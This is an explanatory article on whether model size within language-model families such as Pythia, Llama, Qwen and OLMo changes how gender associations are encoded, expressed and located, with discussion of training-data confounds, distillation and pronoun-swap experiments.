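# Does parameter count change how language models of one family store gender associations?

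## What it means for a model to store a gender association

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. In a worked example from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), the text "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" with a probability of about 22.4% and by "he" with a probability of about 3.1%. Nothing in the prompt indicates the nurse's gender, so the higher probability of "she" comes from the text on which the model trained. A gender association is a learned link of this kind between a word, such as "nurse", and a gender.

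Developers usually release language models in families whose members share a general design and differ mainly in parameter count, the number of learned weights. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven openly available sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion (0.5B) to 72 billion parameters. Someone who has tested the 7B model for gender bias would want to know how much of the result holds for the 72B model. That depends on whether the two models store gender associations in the same way, and "store" can mean several things.

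### From prompt to probability

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. When a model processes a prompt, it combines its weights with numbers that represent the text. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt. The model stores an association between "nurse" and "female" in the combined effect of many weights on the word "nurse", not in a single entry.

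Most of the models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation step by step. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. "The nurse said that" gives four lists, one per position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and MLP neurons. For each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. An MLP neuron works on a single position. Its input weights detect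 a pattern, and the stronger the match, the more of its output weights the layer adds to that position.

Adding is all that any component does. At each position the model keeps a running sum, which starts as the embedding and collects the output of every head and every MLP block on the way up:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{layers}} m_\ell$$

Here $a_h$ is what head $h$ added, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP neurons of layer $\ell$ added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which the components pass information to one another.

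The model makes its prediction at the last position, "that", but the word with the gender association, "nurse", is two positions earlier. MLP neurons cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head has to. (Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which word tends to follow the current one. Its prediction after "that" would be the same for a nurse and an electrician.) The head may carry gender, if early neurons have already added "female" at the position of "nurse". Or it may carry the occupation, which later neurons at "that" use to make "she" more likely, and this can produce exactly the same probabilities as the first route.

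In the last step the program multiplies the final sum by one learned vector per vocabulary word, which gives each word a score, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. For two words the ratio of probabilities depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})} = x_{\text{final}} \cdot (u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}})$$

With 22.4% and 3.1%, the left side is about 2.0. Because $x_{\text{final}}$ is a sum, the 2.0 is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP block (ignoring a rescaling just before the last step). In principle, we can therefore calculate how much each component contributes directly to the association. This doesn't fully explain which components produce it, because a head may contribute nothing directly and still supply input that a later component depends on.

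### What changes when a model gets bigger

Developers always change more than one thing when they raise a model's parameter count. The table lists some members of Meta's Llama 3 family, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and of Pythia, a research family that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for comparisons across size (*Pythia*, 2023). Width is the length of the list of numbers at each position in the text.

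| Family | Size | Layers | Width | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| Pythia | 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Pythia | 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Pythia | 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 |
| Llama 3 | 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 128 |

Llama 3 405B has about fifty times the parameters of the 8B model, with roughly four times the layers, four times the width and four times the heads per layer. These don't always increase together. Pythia 1.0B is wider than Pythia 410M but has fewer layers and fewer heads per layer, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers where the 3B has 36. The learning rate also falls with size in both Llama 3 and Pythia. Qwen2.5 models up to 3B use one matrix both to embed input words and to score output words, while the larger ones use two. The input and output vectors for "she" are therefore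 identical in the smaller models but can differ in the larger ones. If a study finds a difference between the 3B and the 7B, it has measured the combined effect of all the settings that changed between them.

Components are also harder to compare between models of different sizes. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads and the 405B has 16,128, so switching off ten heads disables a much smaller share of the larger model's heads. Layer 16 is halfway through the 8B model but near the start of the 405B. Researchers therefore often compare layers by relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, which matches layer 16 of 32 with layer 63 of 126.

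Width gives some reason to expect larger models to store gender associations differently. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running sum has dimensions, so the neurons have to share them. In a wider model the sum has more dimensions, which leaves more room to keep gender apart from whatever else the model represents about nurses. Whether trained models use the room this way has to be tested.

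### Encoded, expressed, located, retrieved

A study of gender associations may measure whether the association is present in the activations, how strongly it shows in the output, where in the network it sits, or what computation carries it from the weights to the output. These properties can vary independently, most visibly the first two.

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured both on the same prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse". For the encoded association they took activations for contrasting pairs like "woman" and "man" and computed a gender direction, the direction in activation space along which the female words differ from the male ones. A profession's score at a given layer is how far its activations lie along that direction, averaged over six neutral openings ("My friend", "A person" and so on). For the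 expressed association they had the model continue each prompt, 60 times per profession, and a second model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_F - n_M}{n_F + n_M + n_N}$$

and runs from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female). A score near zero covers two quite different behaviours, an even split between women and men and a refusal to assign any gender at all.

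Further training to reduce the models' gender bias moved the expressed score for "electrician" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from −0.90 to −0.17. The encoded scores shrank only a little, and professions stayed in much the same order along the gender direction. When the prompt asked for a description in the style of the 1950s, the stereotypes returned at full strength. So a model can encode an association that it hardly expresses.

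Conversely, a model may encode an association without using it. Vig and colleagues stress that a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, shows only a correlation, so the information it finds may be there by coincidence. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. When Bouchouchi and colleagues erased (ablated) the gender direction from the original model's activations, the spread of expressed scores across professions dropped from 0.44 to 0.08, so in that model, at least, the encoded association affects the output.

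All three models in their experiment have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it cannot show an effect of size, but it does show why size comparisons must keep base models and instruction-tuned models apart. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and to decline some of them, which can change what it expresses without much changing what it encodes. Alibaba's team included "debiasing" among the qualities that its reward model scored during Qwen2.5's reinforcement learning. Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models in post-training, so those sizes were not tuned independently. If two instruction-tuned models in a family differ in how often they write "she" after "nurse", the cause may be parameter count or a difference in how the tuning affected them. Base models allow a cleaner comparison, although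 people mostly use instruction-tuned ones.

Location and retrieval are harder to determine than the other two. Finding that an attention head in layer 10 matters identifies a location, but it doesn't show whether the head moves information about gender or about occupation, which is a difference in retrieval.

### Factual and stereotypical gender

"The sister said that" also makes "she" more likely than "he", and nobody would want to correct that. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) distinguish factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning ("sister", "king"), from stereotypical gender, which reflects a social pattern and can vary with time and culture ("nurse", "pilot"). Some cases are disputed, such as first names. They follow common practice and count names as factual, but concede that inferring a gender from a name can be wrong.

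The distinction matters when comparing models of different sizes because larger models are generally better at predicting text. If a larger model predicts "she" after "actress" more reliably, it has become more accurate about English, but a test that averages results for "actress" and "nurse" would count that improvement as added bias.

In Llama-3.1-8B, stereotypical and factual gender associations seem to rely on much the same components, which makes them hard to separate. Veloso and Schütze extracted circuits from the model, meaning small sets of components and connections that reproduce most of its behaviour on a task. The circuit for naming the gender of a stereotyped person also reproduced the full model's performance when the prompt contained a pronoun instead. When the researchers switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotypical predictions, the expected gender's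 share of the probability fell from 68% to 47% on stereotypical prompts and from 91% to 80% on factual ones. A comparison within a family could establish whether the overlap is larger or smaller at other sizes.

### Three possible answers

Differences in gender associations between models of different sizes may be only noise. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed, and two runs that differ only in the seed end up with different associations. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compared such runs of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and found that bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs. One run's scores thus account for little more than a third of the variation in another's. Most families contain a single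 run per size, so a difference between the 7B and 72B models' scores for librarians is by itself weak evidence that size has an effect. Averages over many professions should be steadier. Noise becomes a more plausible explanation if models of different sizes differ no more than models of one size with different seeds, and if the differences point in no consistent direction from family to family. Existing models allow a small version of this test. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) applied bias benchmarks to the ten runs at 410M.

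Alternatively, models of different sizes may use the same mechanism but differ in how strong or detailed their associations are. A larger model might favour "she" after "nurse" more strongly, or have distinct associations for rare occupations that a small one treats alike. If so, the same kinds of component should do the same jobs at similar relative depths, the ranking of professions should stay largely the same, and the strength of the associations should change steadily with size, by more than it varies between seeds.

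*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of what this looks like, using a task unrelated to stereotypes. The model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, one group of attention heads detects the repeated name, a second uses this to steer attention away from "John", and a third copies "Mary" to the end. The larger Pythia models tested, up to 2.8B, used the same core steps with small differences, such as a type of head missing from the smallest model's circuit. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. For a task on gendered pronouns, the correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.6, based on only a handful of models. That task starts from names like "Paul", so it concerns factual gender, and Tigges and colleagues traced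 the algorithm step by step only for the John and Mary task. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

Finally, size may change where the association is stored or how the model computes it. A small model might store the gender of "nurse" in the embedding, while a large one computes it in the middle layers from the rest of the sentence. Strong evidence of such a difference would be an intervention that removes the association in one model in the family but fails at the corresponding place in another.

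Finding a gender association in different places in two models would not by itself show that the models use different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. Within one model the circuits looked different, but so did circuits from repeated extractions under identical conditions. When the researchers ran each circuit on the other's inputs, a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model above 70M. An equivalent test is harder between models of different sizes, because their widths differ and no head in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Researchers can instead compare what components do: which word each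 takes its information from, what it adds to the running sum, and how removing it affects the model's predictions of "she" and "he".

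## Which model families share their training data

A difference between the small and large models in a family is evidence about the effect of size only if the developer trained them on the same text, in the same order and for the same number of tokens. The developer must also not have used one model's outputs or weights to make another. Pythia meets these conditions, but the developers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 have not published enough to tell whether those families do.

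### Same text, same order

Biderman and colleagues trained all eight Pythia models, from 70M to 12B parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. Each model received 143,000 weight updates, each using 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so update 50,000 used the same sentences for the 70M model as for the 12B. Developers normally train small models with smaller batches. To keep the runs alike, Biderman and colleagues used four to eight times the usual batch size for models below 1B, and training still went smoothly. They also published the data, software that reconstructs each batch, and 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) per model, so anyone can look up what a model had processed by a given point in training.

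The Pythia models are trained on the same text in the same order, which removes one source of random variation between runs. The other source, the random starting weights, remains because a model with a width of 512 cannot start from the same weights as one with a width of 5,120. The learning rate also differs between models.

The team also trained a second copy of the whole family on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. This version had 207 billion tokens, so each model went through the text about one and a half times. Scores on general benchmarks showed no harm from the second pass.

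No such checks are possible for OpenAI's GPT-2, an older family of four models with 124M to 1.5B parameters. OpenAI released only one checkpoint per size and never published the training text, so outsiders cannot establish the order in which the four models processed it.

### Same sources, different amounts

The Allen Institute for AI also publishes its training text, but its larger models trained on more tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.05 trillion tokens for the 7B model, 5.6 trillion for the 13B and 6.6 trillion for the 32B. In the main stage of training, all three used the same mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of it from the web. The 7B model went through this mix once and the 32B about one and a half times.

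The effect of repeated data could be mistaken for an effect of model size here. If a second pass over the training data strengthens the link between "nurse" and "she", the 32B model will show a stronger association than the 7B even if both learned the same amount from the first pass. The deduplicated Pythia models can be used to estimate the effect of repetition, because they all begin their second pass at the same point in training.

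The OLMo 2 runs also differ in batch size and in their second training stage. The 13B and 32B models used batches twice as large as the 7B's, so the 32B processed more text than the 7B in the main stage but with fewer updates, roughly 720,000 against 930,000. The second stage, which Walsh and colleagues call mid-training, was short and used selected web pages, academic papers, mathematics and instruction data. They ran it three times for the 7B model, on 50 billion tokens each time, and averaged the resulting weights. For each of the larger two, they averaged the weights from three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion.

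Late additions like these may matter more for small models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a test in which Meta added the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks at the end of pre-training. The 8B model's scores rose by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, while the 405B model's hardly changed. Gender associations may not behave the same way, but if they do, a final stage rich in biographies could shift the 8B model's associations and leave the 405B's almost unchanged. Size would then affect how strongly the last training text influences the model, not how the model stores the association.

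The training differences between the OLMo 2 models are at least documented, and researchers can work around some of them. The institute released thousands of intermediate checkpoints, so a study can compare the 7B and 32B models after equal numbers of main-stage tokens, although the models will still differ in batch size and learning rate. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer 7B and 32B model, which the institute also released with data from the successive stages of development.

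According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta trained the larger Llama 4 model, Maverick (400B parameters), on less text than the smaller one, Scout (109B): about 22T tokens compared with about 40T. Both models use only 17B parameters for any one token, so it isn't obvious that Maverick should count as almost four times larger. The amount of text rises with size in OLMo 2 and falls in Llama 4, so a trend that appeared in both families would be hard to explain by the amount of text alone.

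### One figure for a whole series

For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the developers describe the training text only in general terms. Llama 3 405B trained on 15.6T tokens, and Meta used "similar recipes" for the 8B and 70B models. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card lists over 15T tokens and a December 2023 cutoff for all three sizes, so the amounts of training text are close.

The Llama 3.1 models may still not have trained on the same text. While the 405B model was training, Meta raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages, and cut back on sources it had come to consider poor. The phrase "similar recipes" doesn't specify whether the 8B and 70B models got the same changes at the same points. Meta gives rough proportions for the final mix: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The European Open Source AI Index,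 which rates how open AI models are, therefore goes too far when it concludes that nothing is known about Llama 3.1's training data. But nobody can use those proportions to check whether two sizes trained on the same documents.

The 8B and 70B models in the first Llama 3 release, from April 2024, were not trained on identical text. Meta gives a cutoff of March 2023 for the 8B model and December 2023 for the 70B. The extra nine months of web pages probably change little about how a model associates a word like "nurse" with gender. Still, a study has to specify whether it used Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, because the names are easy to confuse and only the later release has a common cutoff.

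Alibaba's team gives a single figure of 18T tokens for Qwen2.5, with no breakdown by size in its account of pre-training, so it is risky to assume that all seven models, from 0.5B to 72B, trained on all 18T. For the previous generation, *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states in its introduction that all models trained on over 7T tokens, but its table of model settings lists 12T for the 0.5B model. The team had produced a 12T-token dataset by relaxing its quality threshold, found that a model trained on it was not much better, and kept the stricter 7T version for the larger models to save costs.

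Qwen2-0.5B differs from Qwen2-1.5B in the quality of its training text as well as in size. If the less strictly filtered pages contain more stereotyped writing, the 0.5B model will have stronger stereotypes for that reason, and a comparison across the family will show bias falling as models grow. Leaving out the 0.5B model avoids the problem in Qwen2. Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether Qwen2.5 has a similar exception. Alibaba also used several data mixtures in turn during Qwen2.5's pre-training without publishing their order, and developed formulas for choosing the batch size and learning rate to suit each model's size.

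Fine-tuning is better documented than pre-training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* mentions that the first fine-tuning stage of Qwen2.5-Turbo, a model available only as a hosted service, used the same data and training steps as the other Qwen2.5 models. The instruction-tuned models therefore seem to share this stage, though it is unclear how much pre-training text they share.

### Small models made from large ones

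Meta derived the two small text models in Llama 3.2, which have 1B and 3B parameters, from Llama 3.1 rather than training them independently. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement, the company started by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which involved removing parts of the network and adjusting the remaining weights. It then trained the pruned models further, using the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets, a step called distillation.

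Distillation changes what a model learns from a sentence. In ordinary pre-training, the quantity to minimise at each position is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p(w^*)$$

where $w^*$ is the word that actually comes next and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. In the usual form of distillation it is

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_w q(w)\,\log p(w)$$

where $q(w)$ is the larger model's probability for each word $w$ in the vocabulary. This loss is lowest when the small model's probabilities equal the large model's.

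Suppose the training text contains "The nurse said that he". Ordinary training makes "he" more likely. But if the larger model gives "she" 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, as in the example at the start, distillation trains the small model to prefer "she" by about seven to one, whichever word comes next in the text. The small model learns its gender associations from the larger model and only indirectly from the text. If the larger model exaggerates a pattern in the text, the small one is likely to learn the exaggerated version.

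Training small models to reproduce the probabilities of larger ones can mislead a size comparison. It can hide an effect of size, because a 1B model trained this way on the 8B and 70B models may resemble them more than an independently trained 1B model would. It can also create an apparent effect. In a series of 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B models, the training method changes between 3B and 8B, so a jump in bias scores at that point could come from the method.

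Pruning also makes it harder to compare mechanisms across sizes. Llama 3.2 1B was pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, so its attention heads descend from those of the larger model. If researchers find that the two models retrieve the gender of "nurse" with similar heads at similar relative depths, the small model may have inherited those heads. The match would therefore be much weaker evidence for a common mechanism across sizes than one between two Pythia models.

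The training text also differed. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* describes a new mix of public data and up to 9 trillion tokens, compared with over 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. The 11B and 90B Llama 3.2 models are Llama 3.1 text models to which Meta added components for processing images, keeping the language-model weights fixed while training those components. The 1B, 3B, 11B and 90B models therefore differ in more than size, although Meta released them together.

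A larger model can also start from a smaller one's weights. Yang and colleagues built the 57B member of Qwen2 from the 7B. They copied blocks of MLP neurons many times, shuffled the copies, reset half of their weights to random values and trained the result on another 4.5T tokens. One model can also influence another without sharing weights, through the text it generates. Alibaba used 72B models of the previous generation to generate text on mathematics, code and general knowledge for Qwen2.5's pre-training data. If this text contains gender stereotypes, every Qwen2.5 model trained on it may have learned some of them from a 72B model.

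Base models allow a cleaner comparison than instruction-tuned ones, but they aren't always available. *Olmo 3* notes that Alibaba has released no base version of Qwen3-32B. Even base models may have trained on instruction data, which both Qwen2 and OLMo 2 include in their pre-training.

The table grades each family by what its developers have documented. "Controlled" means every size was trained on the same text, in the same order, for the same number of tokens. "Partly controlled" means the documents establish some of these conditions, and "unknown" means they don't establish whether any two sizes were trained on the same text.

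| Family | What the sizes share | What differs or is undisclosed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M–12B | Text, order, 300B tokens, batch size | Learning rate | Controlled |
| OLMo 2, 7B–32B | Published data mixes | 4.05T to 6.6T tokens, batch size, length of mid-training | Partly controlled |
| Qwen2, 0.5B–72B | 7T-token dataset from 1.5B up | 12T-token dataset for the 0.5B; 57B built from the 7B; order undisclosed | Partly controlled |
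| Llama 3.1, 8B–405B | Over 15T tokens, December 2023 cutoff | Exact text and order undisclosed | Partly controlled |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Data description, pruning from the 8B, larger models as targets | Text, token count and method all differ from Llama 3.1 | Partly controlled with each other, not with Llama 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | Fine-tuning data, apparently | Text, order and token count for each size undisclosed | Unknown |
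| GPT-2, 124M–1.5B | Undisclosed | Training text unpublished, one checkpoint per size | Unknown |

### Training length

Even in Pythia, small models get far more text per parameter than large ones, which is unavoidable when every model trains on the same number of tokens. Pythia 70M trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and Pythia 12B on 25. Without the embeddings, which Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding when measuring size, the figures are about 15,900 and 26. The gap widens because embeddings make up almost three quarters of the smallest model.

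A study can train models of different sizes on the same text or on the same number of tokens per parameter, but not both. To match Pythia 12B's 25 tokens per parameter, Pythia 70M would have to stop after 1.75 billion tokens, or about 830 of its 143,000 updates, and would train on less than 1% of the text used for the 12B model.

Llama 3.1 has a similar imbalance, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8B model and 39 for the 405B. Meta estimated that 405B was close to the best size for its compute budget, and deliberately trained the smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal because this improves them without making them more expensive to run. If all Qwen2.5 models did train on 18T tokens, the 0.5B had 36,000 tokens per parameter and the 72B had 250.

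The final checkpoints of a family's models may therefore represent different stages of learning. A small model's gender association for "librarian" may have settled long before the end of training, while a large model's is still changing. The gap between them would then depend on when the developer stopped training. Researchers can test this with Pythia's checkpoints by checking whether each size's scores have levelled off.

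Biderman and colleagues found a case, not involving gender, in which a difference between small and large models depended on how long they were trained. They measured whether models do better on tasks whose key terms occur often in the training text. In models of 2.8B parameters and up, the correlation between term frequency and performance appeared only after 65,000 updates, 45% of the way through training. It remained largely absent in smaller models. If they had stopped training at 100 billion tokens, they would have found no such difference between small and large models.

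## Training experiments that change size and hold the data fixed

Pythia's models all share the same training text. Biderman and colleagues altered this text, repeated the last part of training at four model sizes, and measured how much each model's gender associations changed. This is probably still the most direct evidence on how size affects such associations.

### Swapping pronouns late in training

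Biderman and colleagues retrained the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models that had been trained on deduplicated text, starting from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. This covered the last 7% of training, or about 10,000 updates. They used the same text in the same order but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, so "The engineer said he" became "The engineer said she". They also retrained the 1.4B model from 63 billion tokens before the end. Each retrained model's training differs from the original's only in the pronouns in this late portion of the text.

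They measured the effect with two benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability. A model with no preference scores 50%. WinoBias has sentences with two occupations. In one sentence, a mover greets a librarian and asks the librarian where some books are. The prompt asks whether "him" or "her" could replace the second mention of the librarian. Nothing in the sentence indicates the librarian's gender, so the model can only go by a stereotype or a general preference for one pronoun. The score is the share of stereotypical answers, and chance is 0.5.

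The swap lowered both scores at every size. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models started out more biased and changed the most. The differences are modest, since the whole plot, reprinted in van der Wal's thesis *Taking a Step Back* (2026), spans about 47.5% to 65%. On WinoBias, the 6.9B model went from mostly stereotypical answers to mostly anti-stereotypical ones during retraining. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, barely fell.

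The flip at 6.9B is odd. If "her" is the stereotypical answer about half the time, a model that always answered "her" would score about 0.5. To score lower, it has to answer "her" more often for male-dominated occupations, such as mover, than for female-dominated ones, such as librarian. Perhaps the swap changed the text about male-dominated occupations most, because that text had the most masculine pronouns to replace, and the model overcorrected.

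Biderman and colleagues hypothesize that larger models have more capacity to learn complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. This would explain why they give fewer stereotypical answers on WinoBias and why the swap affects them more. To explain why larger models show more bias on CrowS-Pairs, however, the researchers suggest that greater capacity makes these models learn biased features more strongly. The experiment tested neither explanation.

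The result also differs from Meta's test with late mathematics data, which improved Llama 3 8B and left the 405B almost unchanged. In Pythia the late text had its largest effect on the largest model. Learning rate doesn't easily explain this, because the 6.9B model's peak rate is about an eighth of the 70M model's, and both fall to a tenth of their peak by the end of training. Rates are hard to compare between models of different widths, though. The larger models may hold gender associations in a form that new text can overwrite more easily, or they may fit whatever text came last more closely. Van der Wal also points out that it is an open question whether changes to the data work better in some phases of training than in others. If the swap came in the first 7% of training, the order of effects across sizes might be different.

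A second comparison on Pythia lets the models avoid choosing a gender. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used WinoBias sentences in which a pronoun clearly refers to one of the two occupations, then asked about the gender of each. The models could answer "male", "female" or "not specified", and "not specified" is correct for the occupation that the pronoun doesn't refer to. Throughout training, Pythia-6.9B gave more probability to the gendered answers, especially "male", than Pythia-160M did on questions about that occupation.

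The 160M model may not have been doing the task at all, so this difference may not mean that the larger model makes more assumptions. The 160M model's accuracy stayed close to zero on questions where "female" was correct. Patel and colleagues also measured the third option by the probability of its first word, "not", which is so common that a weak model may give it a high probability for reasons unrelated to gender.

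Their results for 6.9B alone are easier to interpret. After about 80,000 of the 143,000 updates, the model became better and more confident at answering "male" than "female". Stopping training there would have reduced the gap between the two answers on their measure from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%. So comparing 160M and 6.9B at the halfway point could have given a different result from comparing them at the end.

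Patel and colleagues also calculated the stereotype score from the pronoun experiment for the 6.9B model. They read its slight fall during training as a slight increase in bias, which makes sense only if the score was already below 0.5. Biderman and colleagues, however, describe their 6.9B model as stereotypical before the swap. The discrepancy may come from the prompts or the training text, but it is a reason not to rely much on the exact point at which a WinoBias score crosses 0.5.

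### The same sizes on different text

The Pythia models can show the effect of size only for training on the Pile. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) varied both model size and training text. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, at 11.3M, 29.1M, 41.7M and 110.1M parameters. They trained each size once on English Wikipedia, once on the English part of CC-100 (a large web scrape), and once on both in alternation. All twelve models received 8,000 updates, and models trained on the same corpus processed the same tokens.

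For gender, they used templates such as "[pronoun] is a nurse" with 28 occupations and calculated

$$\text{gap}(y) = \log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{\text{he}}}$$

Here $p_{y,\text{she}}$ is the probability of "she" when the sentence names occupation $y$, and $\pi_{\text{she}}$ is its probability when the occupation is hidden too. Dividing by $\pi$ removes any general preference for one pronoun, so the gap reflects what the occupation contributes. A gap further from zero means a stronger association.

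They also had each model complete sentences about some 50 identity groups, such as "Muslim people are [blank]", and used a separate classifier to rate how negative the 20 most likely words were. Both measures cover associations that the pretrained model expresses. Finally, they fine-tuned each model to detect toxic sentences and counted how often it wrongly flagged harmless sentences that mention one of the groups.

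| Measure | Wikipedia | CC-100 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap across occupations | Rises slightly with size | Falls with size | No consistent trend |
| Negative completions about identity groups | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Harmless sentences flagged as toxic, after fine-tuning | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Gender stereotypes appeared to grow with model size when the training text was Wikipedia, but to shrink with size when it was CC-100. An experiment that holds the text fixed therefore measures the effect of size for that text, and the direction of the effect may not carry over to another corpus.

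Ali and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Wikipedia has significantly more masculine pronouns near "professor" and "teacher" than CC-100 does, and they suggest that larger models pick up more of this pattern. But CC-100 has significantly more feminine pronouns near "nurse" and "teacher", so larger models could pick up stereotypes from it too. Their explanation therefore fits the rise on Wikipedia better than the fall on CC-100. Small models trained on CC-100 may learn crude links between occupations and pronouns that larger ones refine, though nobody has tested this.

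False toxicity flags fall partly because larger models make fewer mistakes overall, which leaves less room for differences between groups. But "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" remained outliers at every size, which Ali and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuning data. As size increases, an association can therefore grow in a model's own predictions while a classifier built on that model makes fewer errors.

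These models are tiny by current standards. They were also trained for only 8,000 updates, so the larger ones may have been further from fully trained than the smaller ones. Each combination of size and text had only one model, so the slight rise on Wikipedia could also be due to the random starting weights. The rise in negative completions is more convincing because it appears with all three kinds of text.

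### Fairness scores on Pythia

The pronoun experiment and the BERT study each cover at most four model sizes. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested seven sizes of Pythia, along with other families, on sentences that shouldn't favour either gender.

The researchers counted how often each word in the Pile occurs near "she" and near "he", and chose 500 words with almost no lean toward either pronoun. They had ChatGPT write short sentences around these words, then made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun. After removing unnatural pairs and those with gendered vocabulary, they had benchmarks with sentences of up to 5, 10 or 20 words. The benchmark with the shortest sentences, USE-5, has 4,404 pairs. A typical pair is "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here".

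The fairness score is the percentage of pairs for which the model is close to neutral:

$$\left|\log_{10} p(s_F) - \log_{10} p(s_M)\right| \le \log_{10} 1.65 \approx 0.217$$

where $s_F$ and $s_M$ are the feminine and masculine versions. A pair counts as neutral if neither version is more than 1.65 times as probable as the other, and a perfectly fair model would score 100. Belem and colleagues also applied the score to Winogender, 240 pairs of sentences about people in various occupations.

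| Pythia size | USE-5, deduplicated text | USE-5, standard text | Winogender, deduplicated text | Winogender, standard text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 27.3 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| 160M | 14.9 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| 410M | 11.9 | 28.7 | 27.9 | 32.9 |
| 1.4B | 12.9 | 18.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| 2.8B | 22.7 | 18.2 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| 6.9B | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| 12B | 19.9 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

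For the deduplicated models, the USE-5 score falls by more than half between 70M and 410M, nearly doubles between 1.4B and 2.8B, and then drops a little, so the smallest model is the fairest on this measure. On Winogender the smallest model is the least fair, and the score mostly rises with size. The largest increase is between 160M and 410M. Belem and colleagues found no consistent trend with size in any of the six families they compared.

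The threshold partly explains why the scores jump around. A model that made the feminine version 1.6 times as probable in every pair would score 100, while one that made it 1.7 times as probable would score 0. A small shift in a model's overall preference for one pronoun can therefore move many pairs across the threshold at once. Unlike the BERT study's measure, this one doesn't correct for such a preference.

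Overall preferences also differ between benchmarks. On the pairs with the least gendered vocabulary, the deduplicated 12B model leaned feminine by 49 percentage points on USE-5 and masculine by 57 on Winogender. Scores also vary with sentence length. The standard 410M model scored 28.7 on sentences of up to 5 words, 15.1 on those of up to 10, and 27.9 on those of up to 20.

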